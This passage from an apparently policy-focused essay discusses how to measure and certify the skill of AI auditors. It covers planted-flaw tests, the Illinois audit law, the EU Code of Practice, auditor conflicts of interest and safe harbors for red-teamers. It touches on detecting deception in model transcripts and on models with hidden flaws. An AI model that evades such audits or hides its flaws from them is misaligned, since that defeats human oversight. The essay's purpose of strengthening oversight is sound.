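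Re-performance would be much more informative if it used models with known flaws. The oversight body could set an auditing game as an exam, or disguise a flawed model as an ordinary assignment, as Houston's forensic laboratory does when it gives its analysts secret test cases. Either test would directly measure the share of known flaws the auditor finds. The disguised assignment would be harder to arrange, because a developer would have to take part and the auditor would need convincing documents and staff interviews as well as a model.

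The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* in 2025. The document describes practices at member companies and lists independent judgment, technical rigor, a clear method and relevant expertise among the features of a good assessment. It also recommends replication testing, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests. This can expose scoring errors, or results that change with small differences in a prompt's wording. However, an outsider could rerun the tests perfectly without being able to spot a failure that those tests were not designed to find.

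### What the law requires of auditors

Illinois is the first U.S. state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

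The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of AI models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The audit report must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest and list the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. The act doesn't require auditors to show how many failures they can detect. Its competence requirement applies to the auditing organization, so the person who reads the transcripts may have no proven skill.

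This matters less than it might seem, because the law requires an audit of compliance, in which the auditor establishes whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and has adequate internal controls. That probably depends more on examining records and interviewing staff than on noticing deception in a transcript. The bigger danger is that readers will take a favorable report as evidence that the model is sound, when a developer can run every test it promised and still miss a serious flaw.

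The European Union's approach involves testing the models themselves. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

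If the standard for a "qualified" evaluator is too strict, developers may be able to avoid outside testing because nobody meets it, while a standard that is too loose may make the testing of little value. The European Commission has invited experts to help its AI Office develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. The European think tank interface has proposed that the office run an accreditation scheme and exempt developers only after they have searched for an assessor for four weeks without success. The scheme could test evaluators on planted failures. The office might begin by publishing evaluators' scores without setting a pass mark, so that developers could not use a shortage of proven evaluators as an excuse to skip outside testing.

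### Who should run the tests

A lab has the models, transcripts and technical staff to test evaluators, but it has a stake in the results. It may prefer auditors who find little, and if a critic of the lab fails the test, the lab has a reason to ignore her. Evaluators' employers, by contrast, have an incentive to pass them, because every pass helps sell audits.

The airport study had a similar conflict of interest. TSA's local managers decided which checkpoints would take part and when, and its own officers collected the data. Homeland Security asked 12 outside researchers and law enforcement professionals to review the study's methods, but they met for only one day and did not see the data or the complete final report. Several said these restrictions made their job harder.

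Dividing the work would reduce the conflict of interest in AI evaluation. A lab could supply many flawed and sound models or transcripts, and an independent body could choose which to use, keep the answer key, and score the results. This body should publish its pass rates and keep every result, so that a lab can't quietly discard unfavorable ones. Brundage and colleagues want its board to have many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to keep it independent. PCAST similarly proposed a forensic science study group with equal numbers of forensic and other scientists.

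Certified auditors still face pressure from the companies that hire them. If an auditor has a 50% chance of missing a model's flaw, a lab that hires one auditor has a 50% chance of a favorable report. If the lab hires three auditors whose mistakes are independent and shows only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Registering each audit before it begins would make unfavorable reports harder to hide. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor.

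Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that the client will hire her again. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that specialist auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading AI developers. They want the field to look urgently for ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

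Many of the people who know AI models best also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work instead of leading an audit. These rules would limit conflicts of interest without excluding everyone who has worked at a lab, but readers of an audit report need to know who did which work, because a lead auditor with no conflicts could sign a report whose findings came almost entirely from a subcontractor with shares in the company.

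Testing a critic's skill matters when she asks a lab to trust a judgment that nobody can check. If the lab can reproduce her evidence, it should examine that evidence without testing her first.

Critics also need protection from retaliation. The Illinois law protects employees responsible for handling serious safety risks, but not independent red-teamers. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" to protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. A lab could promise this voluntarily. If it doesn't, it might hear mainly from people who can do without access to its models.

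### Access for outsiders and untested people

Requiring credentials to take a test could exclude some of the people a lab most wants to find. A qualifying exam in chemistry would probably have kept Joy Milne, the retired nurse, out of the T-shirt test for Parkinson's disease. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting more academics, including graduate students, and giving them extra training. That would enlarge the pool of auditors but still miss talented people without an academic background.

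Opening the test to everyone needn't let in many unskilled people. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 can judge transcripts with 70% accuracy and the rest are guessing. The two-stage rule from the earlier example requires 24 correct answers out of 40, then 120 out of 200 on new items. About 150 people would reach the second stage. On average, about 19 of the skilled applicants would pass both stages, along with fewer than one of the 980 guessers. If the lab let only applicants with a relevant degree take the test, and half of the skilled people had one, it would exclude ten skilled people before the test began.

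Some tasks require credentials or background checks. An evaluator who works with information about biological weapons needs to know the subject and be trustworthy with dangerous material, and a high score on a detection test is not evidence of either. The lab can use harmless material for the first test and check qualifications only for people who pass. This keeps the test open without giving strangers access to dangerous information.

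People without credentials can also contribute before anyone has measured their skill. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. A lab could apply the same principle to people it hasn't tested:

| Role | Suitable for an untested person? |
|---|---|
| Reporting failures that others can reproduce | Yes, because colleagues can check the evidence |
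| Giving warnings that lead to a short investigation | Yes, if the lab limits the time it spends and records the results |
| Labeling answers used to train or test a model | Only if tested raters also label them |
| Deciding which transcripts nobody else will read | No, because her misses would stay hidden |
| Declaring that a model is sound | No, because her hit rate is unknown |

An untested evaluator could also work through the same audits as a tested colleague, recording her conclusions before seeing the colleague's. Her conclusions would not affect the official result, but she would get practice and the lab would get a record of her judgments. The lab should include some models with known flaws, so that it can check whether she finds them and not only whether she agrees with her colleague.
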